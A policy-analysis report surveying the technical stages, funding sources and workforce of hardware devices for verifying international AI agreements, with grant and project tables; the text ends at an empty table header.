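# Funding Gaps in the Development of AI Hardware Verification

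## What has to be built before hardware can verify an AI agreement?

Hardware verification of AI means checking claims about how AI chips are used, using devices in, on or beside those chips. It would let parties that do not trust each other, such as the United States and China, make agreements on AI and find out whether the other side keeps them. Chips are convenient to check because they are physical. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that states can put verifiable controls on computing hardware more easily than on data or algorithms, the other main inputs to AI.

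Interest in the subject rose sharply in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "pacing" automated AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined the request that August and concluded that governments wanting a reliable international agreement immediately would probably need large-scale inspections or data center shutdowns. Better verification devices would allow narrower limits on only the most dangerous work.

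Suppose two states agree not to train new frontier models for a year. One declares that it uses a certain cluster, a large group of AI chips working as one machine, only for inference, which means running finished models to answer users' requests. The other state wants to know that the cluster is not also training a new model. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, lists this inference-only claim first among its examples of what a future agreement might require.

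If the declaration is false, the honest side has given up a year for nothing and may have lost a strategic lead. Each state may therefore reject a deal that both would prefer to a race. The same problem arose in nuclear arms control, and Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles with helping to make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces possible. Spying alone does not solve it for AI, because states cannot reliably learn in detail what another state computes. The declaring state also cannot simply open its machines, which hold its customers' data and the weights of its models, the numbers that training produces.

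The prover is the party whose data center is being checked, and the verifier is the party that checks it. In a two-sided agreement, each state plays both roles. Cankaya's 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes the worst case, in which the prover is a government working with all its companies to break the rules in secret, and the verifier is equally powerful and would like to steal the prover's models.

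The verifier can check a random sample of the declared work, because a prover that wants to remain in the agreement has to avoid detection every time it cheats. If a share *p* of the declared work is false and the verifier checks *n* items, the chance of finding at least one false item is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 3,000 checks, a verifier has about a 95 percent chance of catching a prover that falsifies one item in a thousand, however large the cluster. The formula assumes that each check finds the falsehood if there is one and that the prover cannot keep any work out of the pool from which the verifier draws, and both assumptions depend on the devices.

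### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the usual overview of the options, draws on a literature review and 18 expert interviews. It describes six largely independent layers of verification for computing on the scale of thousands of AI chips over several months. Three layers use hardware: security features built into the chips, network taps that intercept data, and analog sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Any one layer, if complete, could in principle verify compliance, and several together would cover each other's weaknesses.

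The verification layers that rely on people are available soonest. A whistleblower program needs no new technology, but its value depends on how many accomplices a cheating government needs and how loyal they are. Hardware could eventually make verification much more certain, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the hardware layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially.

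In the example, the verifier must establish that the serving happened as declared, that the cluster had no capacity left over for undeclared work, and that no hidden cluster elsewhere is doing the training instead. Devices in a known data center cannot rule out a hidden cluster by themselves, so intelligence agencies would still have a role even if the hardware were perfect.

### Functions on the chip

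A hardware-enabled mechanism, or HEM, is a change to AI hardware, or to the software running on it, that makes the hardware's use easier to verify. Attestation is the HEM closest to ordinary commercial use. The chip starts only system software that carries a valid signature, then uses a key stored in its circuits to sign a statement of what it is running. Confidential computing, which Nvidia already offers, adds a protected area where work can run without the machine's operator being able to read it. In the example, every chip in the cluster would sign a statement naming the model and the program that serves it.

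Attestation has already worked between parties with secrets to keep. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) recounts how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unpublished questions. Both sides approved the code before the encrypted questions and the model's weights entered a protected area on Google's hardware, and only the institute could decrypt and grade the answers. The institute was willing to rely on Google's protected area, but a rival government probably would not be. Cankaya cites researchers who hid a trojan in a chip by altering only the chemical doping of its silicon, which added no circuits and left almost nothing to find even under an electron microscope. Nuclear arms controllers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust and have produced only extremely simple chips.

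Another part of the problem is checking where the chips are. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, by the startup Lucid Computing, describes a small control board that starts before the server does, checks the server's firmware and gives the server a fixed identity. An auditor can then compare that identity with the place where the server is supposed to be. This could reveal that someone had moved chips out of the declared cluster, but not whether a chip was training or serving.

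The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), an auditable processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor reads data from an AI chip as the chip works and checks them against the agreed rules, here a rule against training, so no outsider has to see the data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists what this "guarantee processor" needs, including dependable access to the AI chip's measurements, enough speed to run the checks, a trustworthy clock, and resistance to an attacker who has already broken through the enclosure. Baker and colleagues class FlexHEG with network taps because it can work by intercepting the data that chips exchange, but it is a borderline case, and its strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

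### Devices beside the chip

A network tap is a device outside the AI chips that records or fingerprints the data passing between them or out of the cluster. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use taps. In Cankaya's design, a tap sits on the only link between a group of chips and the outside world, and the check on our example cluster would run like this:

1. As requests come in and answers go out, the tap computes hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short number that anyone holding the data can recompute, but from which nobody can recover the data.
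2. Only the hashes go to the verifier. The prover keeps the traffic, with a list of what each stretch of it contained.
3. At any later time the verifier picks hashes at random, and the prover has to feed the matching traffic into a sealed set of computers inside its own data center.
4. Those computers, at least one trusted by each side and one by a third party, rerun the declared work. They release a verdict only if they agree.

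Missing or altered traffic counts as a failure. If the declared model cannot reproduce the recorded answer, the two sides investigate. Everything that leaves the group of chips should follow from what went in, so a training run spread over several groups would produce traffic that the verifier could not trace to any user's request. Training inside a single group would be harder to spot this way, so the verifier would also have to account for the chips' time and memory.

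The rerun has to match exactly, which is difficult because AI chips round numbers as they add, so the result depends on the order of the additions. In Cankaya's solution, the prover records the conditions that fix the order: the type of chip, the exact weights, the software, how the work is split among chips, and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and it is a single number.

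*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) moves the tap to the main line between the whole data center and the internet, where a gateway captures the traffic without relying on any chip that both sides must trust. Two other tools deal with what a tap could miss. In a memory wipe, the prover fills its machines' memory with numbers that the verifier can predict, then reads back randomly chosen ones before a deadline that leaves no time to recompute them. If the readings are right, the memory had no room for a half-trained model. Analog sensors estimate the total amount of computing from signals such as power draw, and the declared work has to add up to that total. Lucid Computing is aiming for an error of no more than 10 percent. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, that error could still hide the work of 10,000, so a power meter this accurate could not rule out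 a secret training run without reruns or taps.

These designs are still changing. In a later note, Cankaya called version 0.2 of the MIRI draft outdated because zero-knowledge proofs were closer to practical use than the draft had assumed. Such a proof shows mathematically that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing its private inputs, and could replace the sealed computers entirely.

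### From paper to data center

Six stages separate an idea from a device that a treaty could rely on: a paper design, a bench prototype, a custom chip, an attack by experts, a trial in a data center, and deployment. These stages serve only to organize what follows. The field has no agreed scale, and a design can skip a stage or be in two at once.

A design on paper can show that a state training in secret would have to leave a trace, and that the verifier could find it without reading customers' data. To learn how real equipment behaves, engineers need to build a bench prototype from bought parts or from FPGAs, chips whose circuits they can reprogram after manufacture. In Amodo's memory-wipe experiments, reported by samdorey in *Memory Wipes*, a one-terabyte drive should have taken about four minutes to fill at its advertised speed. It slowed down after about the first 12 gigabytes and took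 an hour and 35 minutes.

Building a custom chip shows whether the same circuits can meet the speed, size and price needed for use in thousands of servers. After tapeout, when the designers send the finished design to a factory, they can fix an error in the circuits only by making the chip again, which is a large part of why this stage costs so much. Some verification systems would not need a custom chip. Cankaya wants a system that fits existing data centers and uses parts already on the market, except possibly for custom-configured FPGAs.

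All of this can work when nobody is trying to cheat, so the device also needs red-teaming, which means paying skilled attackers to try to defeat it before a real adversary does. They need to be skilled because a state could rehearse on a replica in secret and use its method only once it was reliable. A field trial in a working data center, with real workloads and operators, then reveals false alarms. A hash may fail to match because of cheating, a software mistake or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If innocent errors are common, a cheat can hide among them, or the verifier can mistake them for violations and cause the agreement to collapse. Finally, deployment requires the system to work at scale and both governments to accept devices in their most sensitive buildings.

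*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility survey, found in April that the mechanisms treaties need most were still at the research stage. As of late 2026, the main designs stood roughly as follows.

| Design | Furthest stage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Deployed commercially; still research for treaties | MINT Research describes its use in the Gemini test |
| FlexHEG | Paper design | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists it under "requires R&D" |
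| Location checks | Prototype, with a trial in preparation | Lucid Computing plans to test whether it can detect moved chips |
| Network taps with reruns | Bench prototype under construction | Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips |
| Gateway on the main line | Paper design | *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* offers a schematic |
| Memory wipes | Bench prototype | samdorey wiped over 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of working memory on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer |
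| Power sensors | Prototype, with a trial in preparation | Lucid Computing has set an accuracy target for H100 chips |

A design's place on the ladder can make it look more ready than it is. The memory-wipe team also measured speeds on H200 hardware and estimated from them that wiping the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's larger GB200 system would take 43 minutes, but wiping the disks in such a system could take more than a day. Lucid Computing's trial will combine several devices on two servers with eight H100 chips each, inside a working research cluster, and an independent team will attack them. The company says the result will fall short of treaty grade and that the step from two servers to 100,000 chips is unsolved.

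Estimates of how long the work will take depend on what the estimator thinks has to be built. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on data center computing, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. Their scheme includes new special-purpose hardware and a data center that both sides have verified. Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months of a decision, which would require engineers to have already built prototypes that attackers have tried and failed to break.

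## Who pays for this work now, and how much?

As of early December 2026, the grants that donors have publicly labeled for hardware verification total at least $4.6 million. They date from 2024, and about 70 percent of the money came from Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, offered between $2 million and $10 million more, but it has not named any winners on its public pages. The largest newer sum is the $13 million that the startup Lucid Computing reportedly raised from private investors in November 2026, mainly to build up a commercial business.

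Adding these sums together would be misleading because they mix grants, offers and investments. A grant is money a donor has committed, while an offer only gives a range of what the donor might spend. Investors expect a return on their shares, which pushes companies toward work that customers will pay for. The figures below exclude what chipmakers such as Nvidia spend on security features in their own products.

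### The 2024 FlexHEG round

The largest disclosed sum for verification devices came from a grant round in the second half of 2024 that was only for FlexHEG, the auditable processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), three donors expected to give a total of $4.1 million, slightly above the fund's planned range of $1 million to $4 million. Tallinn expected to give $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, $1 million, and the biotechnology entrepreneur Blake Borgeson $0.4 million.

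The fund uses a simulation to allocate money. For each applicant, four advisers, called recommenders, each entered a curve showing how much good an additional dollar would do at each level of funding. The donors then set how much to defer to each recommender, software calculated the grants, and the donors could adjust the result. The method favors a project that one recommender strongly supports over one that all four mildly like. That bias is probably sensible for a field with no agreed design, because it lets several unproven approaches start at once.

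The grants, in thousands of dollars, were as follows.

| Recipient | Type | Tallinn | FLI | Borgeson | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodo Design | Company | 1,094 | 0 | 135 | 1,229 |
| Earendil, security layers project | Company | 682 | 0 | 96 | 778 |
| Earendil, standards infrastructure project | Company | 547 | 0 | 17 | 564 |
| University of Southern California | University | 0 | 493 | 19 | 512 |
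| TamperSec | Company | 376 | 0 | 85 | 461 |
| Oregon State University | University | 0 | 254 | 17 | 271 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | Universities | 0 | 209 | 24 | 233 |
| Mila, in Quebec | Research institute | 0 | 23 | 6 | 29 |
| Center for AI Safety | Nonprofit | 0 | 21 | 1 | 22 |
| **Total** | | **2,699** | **1,000** | **400** | **4,099** |

Companies received about 74 percent of the money, and universities and institutes about 26 percent. Earendil received the most, $1.34 million for two projects, and together with Amodo it took 63 percent of the round. Tallinn supplied about two thirds of the total, all of it to companies. FLI funded only universities and nonprofits, and Borgeson was the only funder to contribute to every grant.

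Every grant was for general support, either of the whole organization or, in Earendil's case, of a named project. Recipients could spend the money as they judged best, and donors reserved none of it for a custom chip, a professional attack or a field trial. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, IFP, August 2026) puts the price of a rack-scale AI system at more than $3 million, so the entire round could have bought only one, with about $1 million left over.

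These figures are the fund's recommendations. It warned that some grants might fall through for practical reasons and that it might add others later.

Tallinn also made a $500,000 grant outside the round in 2024, to the company Saturn Data for work on FlexHEG prototypes, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* page. That brings the labeled total to $4.6 million, of which Tallinn gave $3.2 million.

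### Longview's call for proposals

The next known source of money opened in 2025, when Longview Philanthropy published its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*. Longview expected to award between $2 million and $10 million and accepted applications until June 6. The call covered designs and prototypes, tamper-resistant enclosures that fit existing chips, adversarial testing, workshops, and a focused research organization for FlexHEG. Companies could apply, and Longview was willing to give them grants without taking shares.

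The terms favored devices that could be in use within one to five years, through a firmware update or an addition to existing Nvidia chips. A new chip that needed its own long design cycle would have had a harder time. Longview gave four kinds of prototype priority:

- **Location checks** would estimate where a chip is from how long it takes to answer signals from servers in known places.
- **Offline licensing** would slow a chip down unless it held a valid license.
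- **Bandwidth limiters** would cap the rate at which data can leave a machine, so that a thief could not quickly copy a model's weights.
- **Analog sensors** would estimate how much a chip is computing, or distinguish training from inference.

Only the sensors directly address the kind of claim in an inference-only agreement. Longview wanted the location checks and licenses largely to enforce American export controls, and the bandwidth limiters largely to protect companies' models. It asked for location checks accurate to about 100 to 500 kilometers. That may be enough to show that a chip has gone to another country, but not that a state has moved it from a declared cluster to a secret one across town. Longview also put a low priority on research into hidden backdoors in chips, which are a main source of distrust between rival governments, and would consider only surveys and position papers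 on them. Even if Longview awarded the full $10 million, only part of it would have gone toward verifying treaties between rivals.

The results are hard to trace. Longview Philanthropy aimed to decide within three months of receiving a full application. If it kept to that target, it had probably made most of the awards by early 2026. It later wrote that it had directed more than $50 million to more than 50 projects in 2025 and had "helped catalyze" the field of hardware-enabled mechanisms. It did not say how much of the money went to that field, and even $10 million would have been less than a fifth of the year's total.

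Some of the awards may have come from a private fund. Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organizations between December 2024 and September 2025. Longview does not name them on its public page, but it offers its report on the grants to people considering giving more than $100,000. It says private reporting lets it back ambitious or confidential projects. Longview's much smaller public fund raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025 and made six grants. These included support for discussions between the United States and China on AI and arms control but, judging by Longview's description, nothing for building devices.

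Confidentiality may suit a project that studies how to defeat security hardware, but it makes funding gaps hard to confirm. Longview's call covered enclosures and adversarial testing, two areas often described as neglected. A donor who wants to fund either one cannot tell from public records whether Longview has already paid someone to do the work.

### Support without a verification label

Tallinn's giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund grew in 2025, but hardware was no longer a theme. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommended grants, with Tallinn as the only donor. None of these grants is labelled as FlexHEG or hardware verification, and none is for the hardware companies he backed in 2024. Those companies may not have applied, or they may still have had money from the year before.

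Some of the 2025 money probably reached verification research indirectly. The round recommended general support for four organizations that study verification or the governance of AI chips among other subjects:

- $1.6 million for MIRI, which published Cankaya's system design
- $1.0 million for the Technology and Security Policy Center at the research organization RAND
- $572,000 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy
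- $311,000 for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative

These grants total $3.5 million, but that is only a loose upper limit on what they could add to funding for hardware verification, because all four organizations also do other work. They mostly produce research and policy advice, while companies such as Amodo build equipment. Tallinn also pledged almost $1.4 million of MIRI's award only as a match for donations that MIRI first had to raise from others.

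Results from another round were due in the fall of 2026. The fund estimated that round at $20 million to $40 million, according to Granted AI's grant directory, *1,000+ Opportunities*. Any verification grants in that round would add to the $4.6 million.

FLI has continued to support the field by initiating a workshop in Berkeley, where about 40 people from companies, think tanks, universities and nonprofits spent two days discussing what to build first. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reported that participants mostly agreed on a minimum viable product and that interest in small demonstrations was rising, partly because engineers could build them from parts already on the market. Cankaya also described the field as "still tiny and bottlenecked by talent and funding." The post gives no cost for the workshop, and the $1 million from 2024 is the only amount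 that can confidently be attributed to FLI.

### Public money

Governments have taken an interest in verification, but as of early December 2026 no public program with a stated budget for treaty verification of AI chips is on record. The closest British funder is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which reportedly commissioned the early reports on FlexHEG. ARIA now has different priorities. Its *Safeguarded AI* program builds tools that let AI agents write software and other designs with mathematical proofs of correctness. ARIA names secure hardware as one possible area for a demonstration, so some results could help engineers design a verification device. But a proof that a circuit design is correct does not show that the factory made that circuit, or that nobody has tampered with it since.

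Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has the right expertise but seems to have had no verification team in the summer of 2026. The evidence is indirect. That August, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton urged the institute to create one and run grant rounds. tomsmilton runs Amodo, which could benefit from those grants, and admits to "talking our own book." Someone in that position would probably have known about an existing team, although the institute could have started one since.

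The situation in the United States looks similar. In August, Fist and colleagues recommended that DARPA, which funds advanced research for the military, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) set up verification programs. They also wrote that no organization had a mandate to ensure the technology would be ready if governments needed it soon. Ammann and Dalrymple had asked for a similar publicly backed program a year earlier in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*.

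DARPA and NSF have a joint program on AI and national security called AI Forge, on which they work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It aims to make AI more reliable, easier for its operators to understand, and secure in contested environments. Research on secure computing might qualify for funding, but these aims concern whether an operator can trust its own AI, while a treaty has to let one government check what another government's chips are doing.

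Some public money reaches the field through buildings and staff. A government-funded institute that runs clusters for domestic workloads will host Lucid Computing's 18-month testbed and lead the adversarial testing. Lucid has not given a monetary value for this contribution, and in its description of the project it names neither the institute nor a separate funder. In its account of its own pilot, Amodo also does not say who is paying, although it could spend its 2024 grant on any of its work.

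In October 2026, Nvidia made a much larger commitment of $250 million over five years to AI safety research in Britain. *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* (Dina, 2026) reports that the commitment consists of access to computing power through Nvidia's cloud partners, and that the parties had not yet agreed on anything. Cloud access could help researchers compare the power signatures of different workloads if the cloud company shared its readings. It would do little for a team that needs to attach a tap to a server, open its case or risk breaking it, and it could not pay engineers or a chip factory.

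### Lucid Computing's investors

Lucid's seed round is the only new funding since July 2026 that is clearly connected to verification. The $13 million figure comes from Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026), a post on a small technology site, and still needs confirmation from Lucid or an established news outlet. It is also unclear whether Lucid raised the full amount, because the post gives November 4 as the closing date but includes a calculation that assumes the round "closes in full."

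One unexpected investor, the French property-media group Acheter-Louer.fr, bought 0.24 percent of Lucid for $249,992, which implies a value of about $104 million for the whole company. The other backers include Juniper Ventures, Lionheart Ventures, Halcyon Futures and the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund. Several specialize in AI safety or security and may be more patient than ordinary investors, but they still hold shares in a business that has to find customers.

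Lucid sells signed records of AI model use. When a customer's model answers a request, the system records which model ran, whether it passed the agreed policy checks, and which machine did the work. Lucid combines these records with a registry of chips and with location checks, and it rents out computing power on which the whole system already runs. A European company could use the records to show that its data stayed in the European Union. A buyer could check that the model answering its requests is the one that passed a safety test.

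Some of this would carry over to an international agreement, especially the location checks and the format of the receipts. But the product solves an easier problem than the one rival states face. It relies on protected areas in Intel and Nvidia chips, which a foreign government would have reason to suspect. According to Nexithon Technologies, the product's strongest guarantees hold only when one operator controls the full path the work takes. Under an agreement, that operator would be the prover, the party with a motive to cheat. Lucid's researchers acknowledge that the system also cannot find a secret cluster.

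Lucid will spend the money mainly on engineering, product development, existing client work and sales. An unstated share will pay for a dedicated verification cluster and for first deployments with AI companies, data center operators and public agencies. If Lucid raised the whole $13 million, its new funding is nearly three times the total of all the labeled grants, but the amount available for treaty verification could be a small fraction of that $13 million.

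The disclosed sums, with their dates and status, are as follows.

| Date | Source of the money | Amount | Status | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Tallinn, FLI and Borgeson | $4.1 million | Grants recommended | FlexHEG research |
| 2024 | Tallinn | $0.5 million | Grant | FlexHEG prototypes at Saturn Data |
| 2025 | Longview Philanthropy | $2 million to $10 million | Offered; no awards published in the call | Hardware-enabled mechanisms |
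| 2025 | Tallinn | $3.5 million | Grants recommended, about half of them conditional | General support for four research groups |
| October 2026 | Nvidia | $250 million in computing power | Committed; terms not agreed | AI safety research in Britain |
| November 2026 | Investors in Lucid | $13 million | Investment, reported by one small site | A commercial verification business |

### If the largest funder left

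If Tallinn, the largest funder, had given nothing and no other donor had stepped in, the $4.6 million in labeled grants would have been $1.4 million. The companies, which build most of the devices, would have received $333,000 instead of $3.5 million, a loss of 91 percent. Amodo would have received $135,000 instead of $1.2 million. Universities and institutes received no money from Tallinn, but they depended just as heavily on FLI, which supplied 94 percent of their funding.

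Another measure, the effective number of funders, takes account of every funder's share of the total. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, so three equal funders would give 3. Shares of 70, 22 and 9 percent give about 1.9, which means funding was slightly more concentrated than if two funders had contributed equally.

Longview's awards would change the result, but the field would still depend on a few funders. If Longview gave only $2 million, Tallinn would still be the largest funder, with 48 percent of a $6.6 million total. If it gave $10 million, Longview would account for 68 percent of $14.6 million. The split would be most even if Longview had matched Tallinn's $3.2 million, giving each 41 percent. Longview pools money from several donors, so it could lose one and still have funds, but its public pages don't rule out that some of those donors also funded the 2024 round.

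Recipients can lose support even when a funder stays in the field. Tallinn gave far more to AI safety and related causes in 2025 than the 2024 round distributed, but the companies building FlexHEG parts do not appear among the recipients. A company that must employ hardware engineers for several years cannot easily plan around a special theme that a donor may not repeat.

The public figures fit the only available estimate of total spending. In August 2026 tomsmilton, the head of Amodo, estimated that less than £15 million (about $20 million) had been spent in total on technical research and development of AI verification for international coordination. The true figure could be as low as £5 million to £10 million (roughly $7 million to $13 million). The labeled grants plus Longview's range come to between $6.6 million and $14.6 million, which is close to that lower range. The agreement is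 weaker evidence than it looks, because Longview may not have spent what it offered and some of its money was for export controls. tomsmilton also has an interest in presenting the field as neglected, though someone running one of its main companies should know fairly well how much money has been available.

### One alignment grant for comparison

Philanthropists can now spend much larger sums on AI safety. In 2026 Coefficient Giving, the large American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new organization led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Resolution works on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the grant into a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling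 Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* confirms the total and calls the grant the funder's largest ever for AI safety.

The full grant is about 35 times the money labeled for hardware verification, and the guaranteed part alone is more than five times the upper estimate of everything that anyone had spent on verification for international agreements. A general lack of philanthropic money therefore cannot explain why verification has received so little. The comparison does not show that verification should receive as much, since Resolution plans to hire many researchers at salaries well above nonprofit norms and buy a great deal of computing power, while a small hardware company might struggle to spend $160 million well. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

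Coefficient Giving's own spending on hardware verification is the largest unknown in these accounts. A single $5 million grant, small by its current standards, would exceed all the publicly labeled grants from 2024 and make it the field's largest known funder. The largest publicly labeled grant to a developer of verification devices is still the $1.2 million that Tallinn and Borgeson gave Amodo in 2024.

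## Who does the work, and what have they produced?

In August 2026, IFP put the number of people working on technical AI verification at "barely 50" worldwide, "by some optimistic measures." IFP did not explain how it reached this figure or say whether it counted part-time work, so the figure is probably an informed guess. Mauricio Baker of RAND and Tom Milton, the head of Amodo, commented on the report, and both would know many of the people in the field.

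Fifty people would be a small part of AI safety research. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, 600 of them in technical work. If all 50 worked full time on verification, they would equal about 8 percent of that technical group, or less if many of them also have other projects.

A larger group met in San Francisco on May 17, 2026, for a workshop on the assurance and verification of AI development (AViD). More than 100 researchers and engineers attended, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). The workshop covered much more than treaties, including private audits of AI models and ways to prove which version of a model a company is running. *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026) lists 11 speakers, seven of them from universities. Many attendees were probably cryptography or hardware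 security specialists whom the field could recruit, rather than people already working on verification between states.

### The Berkeley workshop

The Berkeley workshop was smaller, with about 40 people, and dealt directly with international agreements. It probably took place in early spring 2026. Naci Cankaya wrote about it the following week and promised a study of network taps that same month. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, which fits that description, is dated April 2026.

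Attendees included James Petrie and Yannik Mühlhäuser of FLI; Gabriel Kulp, who works at RAND but attended in a personal capacity; Jonathan Happel and Jackson Dean of the hardware company TamperSec; and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They mostly agreed on a minimum viable product that resembled Cankaya's design. It would add devices to an existing data center and use a separate cluster to check declared work, and neither government would need to trust the other's chips.

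The Berkeley group preferred equipment that works beside existing chips. This was a change of direction from the 2024 grant round, which had paid only for FlexHEG, whose central part is a new processor. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online version of the MIRI draft, Cankaya went further and advised the field to give very low priority to AI chips and general-purpose processors that two rival states could both trust.

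The participants had not settled whether to build the first demonstrations with network cards that have their own processors, which are easier to experiment with, or with FPGAs, which are more secure. They also disagreed about how much a finished system would change political decisions. Verification would address the fear that the other side will cheat, but governments may want faster AI progress for its own sake, and then being able to check an agreement would not persuade them to sign it.

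Most of the skills that Cankaya listed as missing were in engineering, such as programming FPGAs, running data center networks, designing analog circuits and handling optical signals. The list also included hardware specialists from high-frequency trading, which already relies on fast taps. For management and diplomacy, it included founders, program managers, arms control veterans and people who knew the Chinese AI industry.

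In May, FAR.AI reported that Amodo, Lucid Computing and RAND were hiring researchers and engineers to develop prototypes, and that Coefficient Giving was running an incubator for people who wanted to start or join an organization in this area. Cankaya thought the shortage of people came partly from the lack of a shared plan, because clear goals make it easier to hire and raise money.

### Policy papers, designs and prototypes

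This section sorts a sample of 22 works by what each mainly provides, to test the common description of the field as mostly policy analysis. The sample includes reports, designs and engineering projects, but not short opinion pieces. The dated works run from April 2025 to November 2026.

Policy writers mainly work out what states could agree on and how they could check compliance. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at MIRI, proposed an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous AI research. Verification is a key part of the plan because the members would not trust each other. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the UN's scientific advisers, explains that computing power suits verification because inspectors can measure it and only a few companies have much of it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could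 Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) looks for research that rivals could work on together. The newest policy paper in the sample, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), has both Chinese and Western authors.

Technical designs are detailed enough for an engineer to find fault with them. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* covers ways information could leak from a monitored cluster without passing through a tap. Its proposed defense combines cheap enclosures, sensors, jamming, guards and surprise inspections. *Zero knowledge verification frontier AI training* presents a way to prove mathematically how a developer trained a model, starting with the simplest kind of large training run. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* is rougher, and its author thinks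 major errors are fairly likely.

Five projects have reached the building stage. Three were mentioned earlier: Amodo's memory wipes, its pilot of taps and reruns, and the devices in Lucid's testbed. The fourth is a prototype that Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented at AViD. It is designed for rerunning AI work and deals with the small differences that can appear when a chip repeats a calculation. The fifth is a set of hardware sensors for telling training from inference. It was approved for funding on the grants site Manifund, according to the site's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*.

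Only one entry, which is software, has gone through systematic attempts to fool it. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to identify training from the activity readings that Nvidia chips already report, without looking at the model or its data. They evaluated 20 families of evasion strategies on nine chip models, over five rounds of improving the monitor and then the evasion. Their classifier was 98.2 percent accurate at choosing between two categories.

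That result would not be enough for a treaty, because the readings pass through software on a machine that the prover controls. The Manifund project, which appears to build on this work, is developing separate sensors to take the measurements instead. According to the project's description, a cheat could falsify the existing readings through flaws in Nvidia's software or through the operating system.

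| Main product | Number | Works |
|---|---|---|
| Policy reports and surveys | 9 | Bucknall and colleagues; UN; Harack and colleagues; Baker and colleagues; Ammann and Dalrymple; Scher and colleagues; *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*; IFP; Shih and colleagues |
| Technical designs | 7 | *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*; Cankaya on taps; *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*; Cankaya on the whole system; MIRI on side channels; *Zero knowledge verification frontier AI training*; *Notes on software based compute usage verification* |
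| Prototypes, finished or in progress | 5 | Amodo's memory wipes; Amodo's taps and reruns; Lucid's testbed devices; Rinberg's reruns; Manifund sensors |
| Software tested against evasion | 1 | Rahman and Tajdari |
| Hardware tested against evasion | 0 | None |

Most of the field's work is on paper, with reports and designs making up 16 of the 22 works, or 73 percent. IFP reached a similar conclusion in August, when it wrote that most promising verification technologies had not yet become working prototypes. Policy is the largest group, with 9 works, or 41 percent. Three of those works, by Harack and colleagues, Baker and colleagues, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, are broad surveys that also cover technical options at length, and moving them out of the policy group would reduce its share to 27 percent.

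The sample is incomplete. It contains nothing from 2024 and leaves out engineers who keep their work private.

The grants look very different from the count of works, because companies that build equipment received about three quarters of the 2024 FlexHEG round. Both can be accurate, since a short policy brief and a rack of servers each count as one work. Hardware also costs more and takes longer to produce, so a grant from late 2024 may still be funding unfinished work. A company could also meet the terms of its FlexHEG grant without publishing anything.

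The grant figures also leave out whatever policy groups such as MIRI spend on verification from their general grants, so counting only labeled grants overstates engineering's share of the money. Counting papers, by contrast, understates how much engineering is done. Neither method shows how many of the 50 people are engineers.

### A small group with several roles

The same people appear repeatedly as authors, advisers and funders.

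| Person | Work on verification | Other connection |
|---|---|---|
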